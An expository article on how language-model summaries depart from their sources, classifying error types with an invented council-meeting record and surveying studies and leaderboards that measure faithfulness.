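# Unfaithful Summaries by Language Models and Attribution to Source Text

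## What a summary owes to its source

Automatic summarization uses software to shorten a document while keeping its most important content. For decades, most programs did this by copying selected sentences. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write new sentences instead, and people now use them to condense meetings, reports and legal papers. A sentence written this way may sound exactly like the document but have no basis in it.

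Take an invented record of a council committee meeting, with its sentences numbered:

- S1: Officer Lind said the bridge repair may cost up to £4 million.
- S2: Councillor Okafor opposed the repair this year.
- S3: Councillor Reyes would support it if the county paid half.
- S4: The committee deferred the vote to 12 May.
- S5: In a survey of 40 residents, 26 were in favour.

A good summary of it might run as follows:

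> The committee put off its vote on the bridge repair until 12 May. Officer Lind said the work may cost up to £4 million. Councillor Okafor opposed doing the work this year, while Councillor Reyes would back it if the county paid half. Of 40 residents surveyed, 26 were in favour.

Each statement there has support in the record. "The repair will cost £4 million" would read just as smoothly, but nothing in the record supports it. Why do language models write such sentences when their input includes the whole document? Attribution is the practice of linking each sentence of a summary to the passage offered as its support. Could a reader use these links to find the errors?

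### Copying and rewriting

An extractive summary copies sentences from its source, while an abstractive summary puts the content into new sentences. Copying keeps the source's names, figures and verbs within each sentence, and lets a reader find the sentence again with a text search. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) point out in *Extractive is not Faithful* that wrong names and verbs, the most frequent faults of abstractive summaries, cannot arise inside a copied sentence.

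The problems arise in the connections between sentences. If a summary copies S3 alone, the word "it" refers to nothing. If it copies only S1 and S4, a reader may well conclude that the cost caused the delay, which the record leaves open. Zhang and colleagues had people check for such problems in 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, produced by 16 extractive systems, and 30.3% of the summaries had at least one. In a summary of a story about an expedition to clear rubbish from Mount Everest, one system put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", though the climbers had died trying to climb the mountain. Outright false connections were uncommon, with 3.9% of summaries containing a pronoun or similar phrase that pointed to the wrong thing and 1.1% containing a false join like the Everest one. Summaries far more often had a phrase with no clear referent (15.4%)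 or a sentence missing necessary context (10.7%), problems that confuse readers more than they misinform them.

Rewriting removes the dangling pronouns, and it can also merge facts from distant pages and suit the wording to the audience. But it makes checking harder. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) measured this in answers to questions rather than summaries, though the operations are the same. At one end of its scale, an answer is a list of passages from the sources. Next come answers that weave quotations together, then paraphrases that convey the same information as the cited quotations, then sentences that convey no more than the quotations do. At the far end, a sentence may contain claims that the quotations lack. Moving along this scale raised perceived usefulness by as much as 200%, but it cut the share of properly cited sentences by as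 much as half, and people took up to three times as long to verify what the answers cited.

In practice the two types overlap. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, measured the share of words in human-written summaries that do not occur in the source article. It was 39% for one-sentence BBC summaries and 17% for CNN and Daily Mail summaries. Language models stay closer to the source than people do. In *Not too long do read* (2025), which compared very short summaries of scientific abstracts, human writers introduced more new wording than any of the models. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, found that even recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, follow the order of the source more closely than human writers and compress it less. A typical machine summary therefore probably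 contains a good deal of borrowed phrasing with new words around it, which makes it look closer to the source than it may be.

### One token at a time

Before a model processes a document, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model takes the instruction, the source and the summary so far, and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. The program then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *N-GRPO* (2026) describes this loop as the basic mechanism of sampling from a language model. Before the softmax is applied, the program divides the scores by a setting called temperature. The lower the temperature, the more the probability is concentrated on the highest-scoring tokens.

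If x is the input and the summary consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole summary is a product with one factor for each token:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

This is the chain rule of probability, which *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) uses to define such "autoregressive" generation. Every factor depends on the source, but none is the probability that the finished sentence is correct.

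Suppose the summary so far reads "Councillor Okafor opposed the repair". S2 makes "this year" more likely to come next, but a full stop is also plausible because the clause is already complete. If the model samples the full stop, an objection to the timing becomes an objection to the repair itself.

The probability of each word depends on both the source and the model's parametric knowledge, which is what it stored in its weights during training. A model needs this knowledge to write a summary, because it includes grammar and the fact that "deferred" and "put off" mean the same thing. It also includes expectations about councils, bridges and what things cost, and a reader can't tell from the summary alone whether a word came from those expectations or from the source.

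This loop never compares a sentence with the source. The source affects each choice of token, but that is weaker than a check. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a chat in which Pam asks Robert to collect balloons from a shop. Robert agrees and tells Pam to text him the address, but the model's summary has Robert "providing the address of the store". The people, the errand and the address are all in the chat, but the summary reverses who gives the address to whom.

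Newer "reasoning" models write intermediate text before they answer. That text can include a look back at the source, but the same loop generates it. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, tested eight reasoning strategies and three reasoning models on eight datasets. Strategies that spelled out the reasoning often made summaries more like human-written ones but could make them less faithful to the source. The reasoning models tended to do the opposite. Giving those models a larger reasoning budget did not reliably help and sometimes lowered factual consistency.

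### Faithful and factual

A statement in a summary is faithful if the source supports it, and factual if it is true of the world. Faithful statements are often factual, but a statement can be either one without the other.

Suppose the clerk wrote down the wrong date and the committee had chosen 19 May. The summary "The committee put off its vote until 12 May" is then faithful to the record but false. Or suppose Okafor chairs the council's finance panel. A summary that mentions this is factual, but it is unfaithful on that point because the record contains nothing about a finance panel.

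Later work usually traces the distinction to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which found both true and false additions in a single machine-written sentence. The source was a BBC article about the choice of a Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The model dated the election to 2016, which was correct, although the article never gave the year. It also called the candidate, Zac Goldsmith, "Zac Goldwin", but there was no Conservative MP named Goldwin. Someone who had only the article could not confirm the year or the existence of a Mr Goldwin.

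Researchers disagree about whether true additions should count as faults. Maynez and colleagues would accept true additions that improve a summary, as when a sports reporter adds context from knowledge of the game. Liu and colleagues provide some evidence for this view from a set of science-news summaries, where the instructions invited explanations of technical terms. When checkers could use only the source as evidence, human-written summaries scored below the average of five models, because writers lost points for explaining things. The human summaries' scores recovered when the checkers also consulted outside knowledge.

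That complaint is fair for popular science, but it carries less weight for a committee record, whose readers mostly want to know what the record contains. If a summary of the minutes mentions Okafor's finance panel, readers will assume that the minutes mention it too. If they don't, the summary has misled readers about the minutes, even if the detail about Okafor is true. Summaries of such records should be judged on faithfulness, and a separate check can establish whether the record is accurate.

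### Entailment and where it needs judgement

The usual precise definition of "supports" is entailment. A passage entails a statement when anyone who accepts the passage must accept the statement. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes this as the statement being true in every possible world in which the passage is true. Entailment need not hold in reverse. S5 entails that more than half of those surveyed were in favour, but "more than half" does not entail 26 out of 40. A faithful summary may therefore be vaguer than its source, but not more specific or more certain.

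Few professional annotators apply the definition that strictly. Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, quotes the guidelines for a series of public competitions that began in 2005. Under these guidelines, annotators were to accept inferences that were very probable but not certain, and later versions explicitly allowed common knowledge, such as that a company has a chief executive. In one example, annotators accepted that a research team that conducted 60,643 interviews with adults had interviewed more than 60,000 adults, although some adults could conceivably have been interviewed twice.

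Rounding causes similar trouble with the committee record. Twenty-six out of 40 is 65%. Most readers would accept "about two thirds of those surveyed", though some would object if "about" were dropped. "Two thirds of residents" is unfaithful on any reading, because the survey covered only 40 people.

Paraphrase is no easier to judge. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) discusses a summary that turns a "converted trawler" into a "fishing boat", though the vessel may no longer have been one after its conversion. It also cites a summary in which parents "jumped in" to a pit to rescue a boy. They may have done so, but the source reports only that they rescued him. Even the good summary of the committee record adds a small detail in this way. It mentions a vote "on the bridge repair", whereas S4 has only "the vote", but the surrounding sentences leave no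 other reasonable reading.

Some inferences need a fact from outside the document. An article describes the golfer Jack Nicklaus as the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963, and a summary says he won the Masters Tournament. The article supports that claim only for a reader who knows that the winner receives a green jacket. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses this example and puts sentences in a separate class when the document entails them only in combination with outside knowledge. About 9% of the 2,044 machine-written sentences labelled for the paper fell into this class. The document entailed another 13% without stating them outright, so judging roughly one sentence in five required more than matching a paraphrase to its original.

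Ding and colleagues also treated quotations from named sources as reliable, so a summary could state their content as fact. Under this rule, "The bridge repair may cost up to £4 million" is faithful to S1, but it fails strict entailment because S1 guarantees only that Lind said so, and Lind could be mistaken. The rule is a reasonable convenience for news digests but a poor one for minutes, where it often matters a great deal who said something.

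Some sentences, such as S2, have two meanings. S2 most naturally means that Okafor objects to doing the repair this year, but it could also mean that this was the year Okafor came out against it. Koupaee and colleagues had linguists examine 770 sentences from summaries of council meetings and similar bodies' proceedings. They judged that 131 of them (17%) could be read in ways that would lead to opposite verdicts on faithfulness. Ding and colleagues marked fewer than 1% of their sentences as ambiguous. Differences in material and definitions probably both contribute to the gap. Koupaee and colleagues counted unstated inferences as a source of ambiguity, while Ding and colleagues put many of those in other classes.

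Once each sentence has a verdict, a summary is usually judged unfaithful if even one sentence is unsupported. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, doubted that human annotators follow this rule. They had five language models judge summaries sentence by sentence, then compared the results with the single label that people had given each summary. On two of four standard test collections, the human labels tracked the average of the sentence verdicts better than the worst one, whichever model did the judging. On the other two, this held for three of the five models. The researchers then examined summaries that people had labeled faithful although all five models objected to some sentence. An annotator checked 78 of the disputed sentences against the sources and found 61 of them unfaithful. Annotators who label this way could easily pass a summary of the committee record that has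 four sound sentences and the wrong date for the vote, and a resident who relied on it would come on the wrong day.

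## The kinds of unfaithful statement

A wrong date and a wrong speaker both make a summary unfaithful. Researchers sort unfaithful statements into kinds so that readers know what to look for. The table shows the kinds that matter most for official documents, using the committee record as an example.

| Kind | In the summary | In the record |
|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic error | "the bridge, built in 1931" | Nothing about the bridge's age |
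| Intrinsic error | "The committee approved the repair." | The committee deferred the vote (S4) |
| Misattributed claim | "Councillor Reyes opposed the repair this year." | Councillor Okafor opposed it (S2) |
| Lost qualifier | "The repair will cost £4 million." | Lind said it may cost up to £4 million (S1) |
| Lost condition | "Councillor Reyes supports the repair." | Reyes would support it if the county paid half (S3) |
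| Overgeneralization | "Residents favour the repair." | 26 of 40 residents in a survey were in favour (S5) |
| Omission | No mention of Okafor's opposition | Okafor opposed the repair this year (S2) |

Unfaithful statements fall into two broad classes, extrinsic and intrinsic errors. Misattributed claims, lost qualifiers, lost conditions and overgeneralizations are intrinsic errors because they distort something in the source text. An omission belongs to neither class because it doesn't add an unfaithful sentence to the summary.

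### Additions and distortions

An extrinsic error adds something that the source neither states nor implies. "Built in 1931" is extrinsic even if the date is right. An intrinsic error contradicts or distorts something that the source does state. The difference affects how much of the source a reader has to check. A reader can refute "The committee approved the repair" with one passage, S4, but has to read the whole record to confirm that it contains nothing about 1931.

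The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" come from Maynez and colleagues, who had four neural networks summarize 500 BBC articles that each already had a one-sentence summary by its journalist. Three trained annotators compared all 2,500 summaries, including the journalists' own, with the articles. They marked any words that the article did not support and labelled them intrinsic or extrinsic. Counting only words that all three annotators marked, the study found errors in 73% to 79% of summaries, depending on the model. Extrinsic errors appeared in 63% to 72% of each model's summaries and intrinsic errors in 17% to 20%.

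The journalists' summaries did no better overall (77% were unfaithful), but few of their errors were intrinsic (7%). The journalists had written these sentences to introduce the articles, which often did not repeat the information. In a second round, annotators used Wikipedia and Google to check whether the unfaithful machine summaries were true anyway. More than 90% of the extrinsic errors were false. The systems are long obsolete and the percentages are out of date, but the terms are still used.

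The basis for classifying unfaithful statements has shifted. Maynez and colleagues classified them by where their material came from. When a model called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", they labelled the error intrinsic because the article mentioned both Khan and the office, though it did not connect them in that way. Ding and colleagues use logic instead. A sentence is "contradicting" if the document entails that it is false. It is "fabricated" if the document entails neither the sentence nor its negation, and outside knowledge doesn't supply the missing support.

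Under the logical test, "The repair will cost £4 million" is a fabrication, because a repair that may cost up to £4 million could cost exactly that. But the repair and the figure both come from S1, so a high count of fabrications does not necessarily mean that a model invents things. Some may be claims from the source with their hedges removed. The older test is more useful for correcting a summary because it identifies the passage that contains the missing words.

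Some intrinsic errors combine two true statements into a false one. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) includes instructions for writing test documents designed to cause this error. In its example, a bank expands its equities desk in London and opens a fixed-income operation in Frankfurt. The faulty summary describes the bank as expanding both lines of business in both cities. The same error in a summary of the committee record could read "Okafor and Reyes opposed the repair unless the county paid half".

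In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) proposed a finer typology based on which part of the text is wrong. Within a sentence, the error can be in the verb ("approved" for "deferred"), the people or things involved, or a circumstance such as the time or place ("19 May" for "12 May"). Between sentences, the error can be in the reference of a pronoun or the link between two statements. Two more categories cover content from outside the article and grammar too broken to interpret.

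### The wrong speaker

A misattributed claim is in the source, but the summary credits it to the wrong speaker, party or document. These errors are hard to spot because the claim is real. A reader who searches the record for "opposed" and "this year" will find both in S2. The record also doesn't strictly contradict "Councillor Reyes opposed the repair this year", because Reyes could be against doing the work this year unless the county pays half.

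Such a swap hardly changes a summary's score on common automatic measures. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) shows this with an invented debate about office spending. John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls the proposal a waste of money, and Ringo would prefer pastries. The researchers scored four summaries of the debate with two standard measures. ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of adjacent words that two texts share, and BERTScore matches words by similarity of meaning.

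The faithful summary had a BERTScore of 0.79. Exchanging John's and Paul's opinions lowered it only to 0.72, and leaving Ringo out lowered it to 0.71. A legitimate paraphrase scored lower than either, at 0.62. On ROUGE-2, the paraphrase scored 0.07 and the swapped version 0.58. Both measures compare whole texts, and a summary that exchanges two speakers still contains all the names and opinions, so almost every word has a match.

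Cunningham and colleagues instead have a second language model read only the summary and extract what it attributes to each speaker. They compare each extract with that person's actual speech, again using BERTScore, and average the results. For the invented debate, the faithful summary scored 0.77, the swapped one 0.50 and the one without Ringo 0.51. The paraphrase scored only 0.56, so the method detects the swap but still distinguishes poorly between rewording and error.

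They then applied it to five models' summaries of 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006. Most of the models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, represented people who spoke in the middle of a debate less accurately than those who spoke at the start, the end or both. The effect was weakest in GPT-5, while two small models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, left out many of the middle speakers entirely. Telling the models to give every speaker equal attention did not significantly change this pattern, but summarizing each speech separately and then combining the results by theme reduced it.

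The summaries were also less accurate for speakers of languages with little text online, even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations. Those translations may have lost some meaning, and the scoring software is less reliable for such languages. The Claude models' summaries covered left-of-centre parties more fully than others, mainly because they left out more of what the other parties had argued. They did not clearly distort those parties' arguments more.

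### Lost qualifiers and lost conditions

A qualifier limits how strongly or how widely a statement holds, as "may" and "up to" do in S1. A condition states what else would have to be true for the statement to hold. A summary has to drop most of its source's words, and details are usually safe to drop because the source still entails the weaker claim that remains, as "A and B" entails A. For example, S4 entails "The committee deferred the vote", which leaves out the date. Removing a hedge or a condition leaves a stronger claim that the source does not entail, as when "A if B" is shortened to A.

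With some verbs, such as "oppose", dropping a detail can make a statement unfaithful. "The town repaired the bridge this year" entails "The town repaired the bridge". But "Okafor opposed repairing the bridge this year" does not entail "Okafor opposed repairing the bridge", because Okafor may be happy to repair it next year. A summary can therefore drop "this year" from the first sentence but not from the second. A program that protected only a fixed list of hedging words, such as "may" and "perhaps", would miss this qualifier.

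"The repair will cost £4 million" omits "may", "up to" and the fact that the figure was Lind's estimate. Restoring only the attribution can make the error worse. "Officer Lind said the repair will cost £4 million" attributes a firm estimate to a named official who gave a cautious one. "Councillor Reyes supports the repair" is similarly misleading because it omits a condition. Anyone counting likely votes would put Reyes in favour, but according to the record, Reyes supports the repair only if the county pays half.

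Summarizing spoken records carries an extra risk, because people often hedge with phrases like "I think" or "sort of" that look like clutter in writing. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that compressing transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos tended to remove conversational hedges. Formal expressions of uncertainty became more common, but not by enough to make up for the loss, and the size of the effect depended on the compression setup. In a council meeting, "I suppose we could" might be a habit of speech or a sign of real reluctance. If a summary changes it to "agreed", the reader can't tell that the speaker may have had doubts.

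### From a sample to everyone

Overgeneralization widens a claim beyond the people, times or circumstances that the source covers. "Residents favour the repair" extends a survey result from 40 people to residents in general. Linguists call a statement like this, with no "some", "most" or number, a generic. A generic can mean some, most or all of a group, so someone could defend the sentence by pointing out that 26 residents did favour the repair, though many readers would take it to mean that the town does.

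Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this in 4,900 summaries by ten models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. The sources were 200 abstracts from leading journals and 100 full medical articles. The researchers used three markers of a broadened claim:

- A statement about a specific group becomes a generic.
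- A result in the past tense moves to the present, as when surgery that "was associated" with less cancer "is associated" with it.
- A description becomes a recommendation.

One trial found that certain weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and left out the doses and the 26-week period.

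Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a broad conclusion by these criteria. When the researchers simply asked for a summary, the number rose to 46 with DeepSeek, 65 with ChatGPT-4o and 89 with LLaMA 3.3 70B. It was 19 with Claude 2, and 31 with the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 40 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Across the study, none of the Claude models' summaries differed significantly from the original abstracts in this respect.

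For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with those that experts had written for physicians in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the machine summaries. The paper's abstract says "nearly five times more likely", which is slightly too strong because an odds ratio above one is always larger than the ratio of probabilities, and the gap is wide when the outcome is common. The comparison covered only GPT-4 models and DeepSeek, leaving out the Claude models that had stayed closest to the abstracts.

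When the prompt told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled. The number of broad conclusions rose from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek, but fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers compare the overall increase to the way people told not to think of a pink elephant end up thinking of one, but they did not test that explanation.

The three markers are grammatical, and the study did not judge whether the broader claims were justified. Changing "was" to "is" can matter because readers differ in how they interpret the resulting sentence. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli et al., 2026) reports how 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees rated research conclusions in generic, past-tense and hedged forms. Laypeople rated the generics as more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists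 did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek gave even higher ratings. A member of the public can therefore read a phrase as a claim about everyone when a specialist would read it as shorthand.

People also make mistakes when they summarize research. *Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles*, an exploratory study too small for statistical tests, found that the models' summaries were comparable to human ones in errors. This is compatible with Peters and Chin-Yee's result, since models could make about as many mistakes as people overall and still tend to draw broad conclusions more often.

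*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studies newer models on a related task, writing research reports that draw on many documents. It calls a conclusion "smoothed" if the evidence supports part of it but the whole is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants. One language model searched the cited documents for support, and another searched for qualifications and counterevidence. A third then scored each conclusion from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant materially misleading.

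All seven systems tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had such scores for at least 22% of their conclusions on every set of questions. For Gemini Deep Research, the figure ranged from 85% to 93%. These rates may be too high, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the scores of 3 or more in a sample. Still, overstatement clearly persists in models newer than those of early 2025.

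In this study, instructions to match claims to the evidence cut the share of misleading conclusions from 61% to 44% for Claude Sonnet 5, and to 25% when the researchers also gave the model the full text of the cited documents. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the instructions alone lowered the share only from 29% to 26%, but adding the full text brought it down to 12%. The contrast with the earlier backfire could be due to the models, the task or the wording, since guidance on how to match a claim to its evidence is more specific than a ban on inaccuracy. Access to the text mattered because Luna had opened only 19% of the documents it cited, and Sonnet 5 only 2%. A model summarizing a single document has the whole text, so its rates could be quite different.

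### True additions, inferences and corrections

Some departures from the source are harmless or debatable. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) labelled 660 summaries by ten models, choosing summaries largely because automatic detectors disagreed about them. They labelled clear and harmful errors "unwanted". They labelled content "benign" if it clearly departed from the passage but a reader would accept or welcome it because world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it. They labelled content "questionable" if some people would call it an error and others would not.

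Suppose a summary of the committee record adds, correctly, that £4 million is a tenth of the council's annual budget. This is benign by that definition, and many residents would be glad to know it. An auditor checking what the committee heard would object to it, as with the mention of Okafor's finance panel. Whether the addition is benign depends on the reader, but it is an extrinsic error for both readers because its relation to the source is the same. A writer who wants to include the comparison can mark it as coming from outside the record.

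A correct inference, such as "Most of those surveyed were in favour", is faithful. The definition of "benign" blurs this by including content that logical reasoning supports. Ding and colleagues handle it better, since they separate what the document alone entails from what needs an outside fact. One FaithBench article mentions the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and a summary gives the year as 2014. The FaithBench annotators all accepted the date as consistent, but Ding and colleagues reclassified it because only a reader who knows when the prize began can work out the year.

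Corrections are the hardest case to classify. Suppose again that the clerk wrote 12 May instead of 19 May, but this time the summary has the right date. Bao and colleagues discuss a similar example, in which a passage claims that water has a smell and the summary has "water is odorless". They count this as unfaithful although it is true, but it is unclear which of their labels applies. World knowledge supports the sentence, as with a benign addition, but the passage contradicts it, as with an unwanted intrinsic error.

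Ding and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the document and outside knowledge never conflict. Their definitions need this assumption because, in classical logic, contradictory premises entail every statement. Without it, a single wrong date in the document would make any sentence follow from the document plus outside knowledge.

In a summary of an official record, a silent correction should count as an error. The model may replace a correct date with a wrong one, and even if its correction is right, nobody learns that the minutes need amending. The summary should keep the record's date and add a separate note if that date looks wrong.

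The FaithBench annotators, most of whom specialized in such errors, often disagreed about borderline cases. Their agreement was 0.75 when distinguishing consistent summaries from those with unwanted errors, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It fell to 0.58 when they also had to identify questionable summaries, with benign additions counted as consistent. Both scores were measured after the annotators had discussed their differences, and agreement in the first round was sometimes as low as 0. A "questionable" label is therefore best read as a record that people disagreed, not as an explanation of what is wrong with the sentence.

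### When every sentence is faithful

An omission is information in the source that a reader needs but the summary leaves out. What counts as an omission therefore depends on the reader's purpose. A resident who wants to attend the vote needs the date but not Okafor's opinion. A reporter writing about the dispute needs both.

A summary can mislead even if all its sentences are faithful. Here is one for the committee record:

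> Councillor Reyes would support the bridge repair if the county paid half. In a survey of 40 residents, 26 were in favour. The committee deferred its vote to 12 May.

The record supports each sentence, so checking them one at a time would find no errors. But a reader would probably conclude that nobody on the committee objected and that the vote was waiting for the county's money. The record contains an objection and gives no reason for the delay. Entailment tests cover only what a sentence states, while readers also draw conclusions from what a summary includes or leaves out, because they expect it to mention any serious opposition.

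Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, tried to measure this effect. They used a language model to identify the arguments for and against each provision in a proposal, then scored how well supported the provision appeared, from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is an even balance. A provision calling for the European Union to continue a programme for better regulation scored 0.47 in the full debate but 0.89 in a summary by Claude Haiku, which kept only one argument against it. The provision scored 0.54 in a summary by Claude Sonnet, which kept six opposing arguments.

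The exact scores deserve little weight because the researchers reported results for only two debates, and the model that sorted the arguments matched human labels 68% of the time. Some of the points it counted in favour, such as a remark that isolation is not an option, have little to do with the provision. But the missing opposition is plain from the lists of arguments.

Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that how much a summary leaves out matters less than whether readers can recover the missing context. They can recover it from a five-sentence record by reading the whole record in a few seconds. But if a summary of 200 pages of debate omits Okafor's objection, readers have no sentence about it to question, and those who have never heard of it have no reason to open the page where it appears.

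## How often current models do it, and how that is measured

Published error rates for machine summaries vary widely. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarization, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for medicine alone. Some models are better than others, but much of the spread probably comes from differences in what researchers count as an error and in who or what checks the summaries.

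### Three ways to check a summary

The oldest method is human annotation, in which people compare a summary with its source and mark whatever the source doesn't support. Researchers still judge automatic methods by how closely their results match human annotations, but careful reading is slow and expensive. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) collected 1,800 summaries of clinical trials. Software scored all of them, and a single annotator scored 51.

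A second method uses an entailment classifier, a small language model trained on many example pairs to judge whether a passage entails a statement. For a new pair, it outputs a probability of entailment, and often separate probabilities that the passage contradicts the statement or does neither. Classifiers need little compute. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested several detectors in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. The smallest had 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, while one of the general-purpose models they compared had 72 billion.

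The third method gives a general-purpose language model the source, the summary and instructions for finding errors. For example, in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to give a reason for each verdict and copy out the first unsupported words they found. People can check these reasons, whereas a classifier gives only a score. But the judging model, like the summarizer, generates its text one token at a time and can misread the source in the same ways.

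### One automatic check, step by step

Suppose a model summarizes the committee record like this:

> The committee put off its vote until 12 May. Councillor Okafor opposed doing the work this year, while Councillor Reyes supports the repair.

The last claim is unfaithful because it leaves out Reyes's condition. A typical program would check the summary in five steps (the scores here are invented):

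1. **Split.** A language model breaks the summary into claims: the committee put off its vote until 12 May, Okafor opposed doing the work this year, and Reyes supports the repair.
2. **Find evidence.** For each claim, the program searches the record for the closest passage, here S4, S2 and S3.
3. **Score.** A classifier or judge estimates how likely it is that the passage entails the claim. Say the scores are 0.97, 0.93 and 0.58.
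4. **Apply a threshold.** With a threshold of 0.5, all three claims pass, including the unfaithful one. With a threshold of 0.6, the third claim fails.
5. **Aggregate.** Under the strict rule, one failed claim makes the whole summary unfaithful. The program could instead report that two claims out of three passed, or average the scores to get 0.83.

Any of these steps can go wrong. If the first one drops "this year" from the claim about Okafor, the program tests a claim that isn't in the summary. If the search misses S3, the classifier has nothing relevant to compare with the claim about Reyes. Since no passage mentions the bridge's age, a low score for "built in 1931" looks the same as one caused by a failed search.

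Many evaluations skip steps in checking a summary against its source. Williams treated each sentence as one claim and the whole trial record as the evidence, then reported the share of sentences with an entailment probability above 0.5. Other researchers give the whole summary a single score. Tamber and colleagues compared scoring whole summaries with splitting them into claims. They used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful summaries that a detector passes and the share of unfaithful ones that it flags. Guessing scores 50%. For one small classifier, splitting summaries into claims raised balanced accuracy from 53% to 67% on one test collection but lowered it from 69% to 61% on another.

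### What recent tests report

Vectara, a company that sells AI tools for working with business documents, has long maintained a public leaderboard of "hallucinations", the field's usual word for unsupported content in a model's output. In November 2025 it switched the leaderboard to a new collection of more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. About half are difficult, such as an extract from a technical manual on how the signals at certain pins determine how a device starts up.

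Vectara gives each model an article and tells it to write a summary at most a fifth as long, using only the information in the article and making no inferences. Vectara's own classifier, HHEM (the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model), then scores the summary from 0 to 1. Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as hallucinated.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then newly released, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Vectara describes these five as "thinking" models, but the ranking alone can't show whether reasoning causes the errors. All of these models now have successors, so the ranking is out of date. Singha Roy and colleagues found overstatements in research reports by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which suggests that newer models still have the problem,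 at least on that task.

Vectara has a commercial interest in these numbers. It sells HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations, and high error rates are good advertising for both. Its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by offering readers the two products. Outsiders can't easily check the results, because the articles are private and Vectara scores the summaries with the commercial version of HHEM. However, keeping the articles private stops developers from tuning their models to the test.

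*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Google, reports much higher failure rates. Its FACTS Grounding v2 test uses requests that people wrote about documents of up to 32,000 tokens. Some requests ask for a summary, others for a rewrite or an answer to a question. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, check each response, which fails if any claim lacks support in the document.

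Evasive responses also fail, even if they are faithful to the source. If a user asks for the main reasons revenue fell in the third quarter, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" fails because it names none of the reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, at 74.2%. GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 62.1% and GPT-5.1 50.0%.

Tamber and colleagues developed FaithJudge, a method that shows the judge other models' summaries of the same article, in which human annotators have marked the errors, before it assesses a new summary. On 150 articles from a collection called RAGTruth, FaithJudge found errors in 14 summaries by an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro (9%), 15 by GPT-4o (10%) and 22 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet (15%). On 72 articles from FaithBench, the collection of hard cases by Bao and colleagues, the rates for the same models were 25%,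 40% and 39%.

Williams took 200 completed clinical trials in cancer, mental health and diabetes from a public registry. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized each trial once each for health professionals, patients and insurers. The prompts told them to use only the trial record and to acknowledge missing data. One annotator scored 51 summaries on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Unsupported claims were the worst problem, with a mean score of 1.55, while the accuracy of numerical results averaged 2.29 and the handling of statistical claims 2.73. These are rough estimates because the sample was small and had only one annotator, but they suggest that telling a model to use only the record often fails.

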